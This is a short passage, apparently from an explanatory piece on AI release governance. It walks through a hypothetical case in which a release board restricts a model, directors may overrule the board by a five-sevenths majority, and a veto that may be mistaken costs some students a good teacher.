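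The chief executive can ask the directors to overrule the release board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors might need the same majority as the board they want to overrule, so here at least five-sevenths of the directors would have to agree. The company would also have to record their names and reasons.

The analysts file the decision along with its main reason, both exercises and the dissent. The restriction expires after a year unless the board finds that the reason still applies. In the meantime, some students lose a good teacher. The veteran may be right that nobody would have misused the model, and if so, the board made a partial false veto.

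The outcome also depended on luck. If the tester had not taken the models away, the board would have had no warning sign to discuss. If only the virologist had objected, the rules would have allowed one extra test but no delay, and the company could have released the model before the result arrived.
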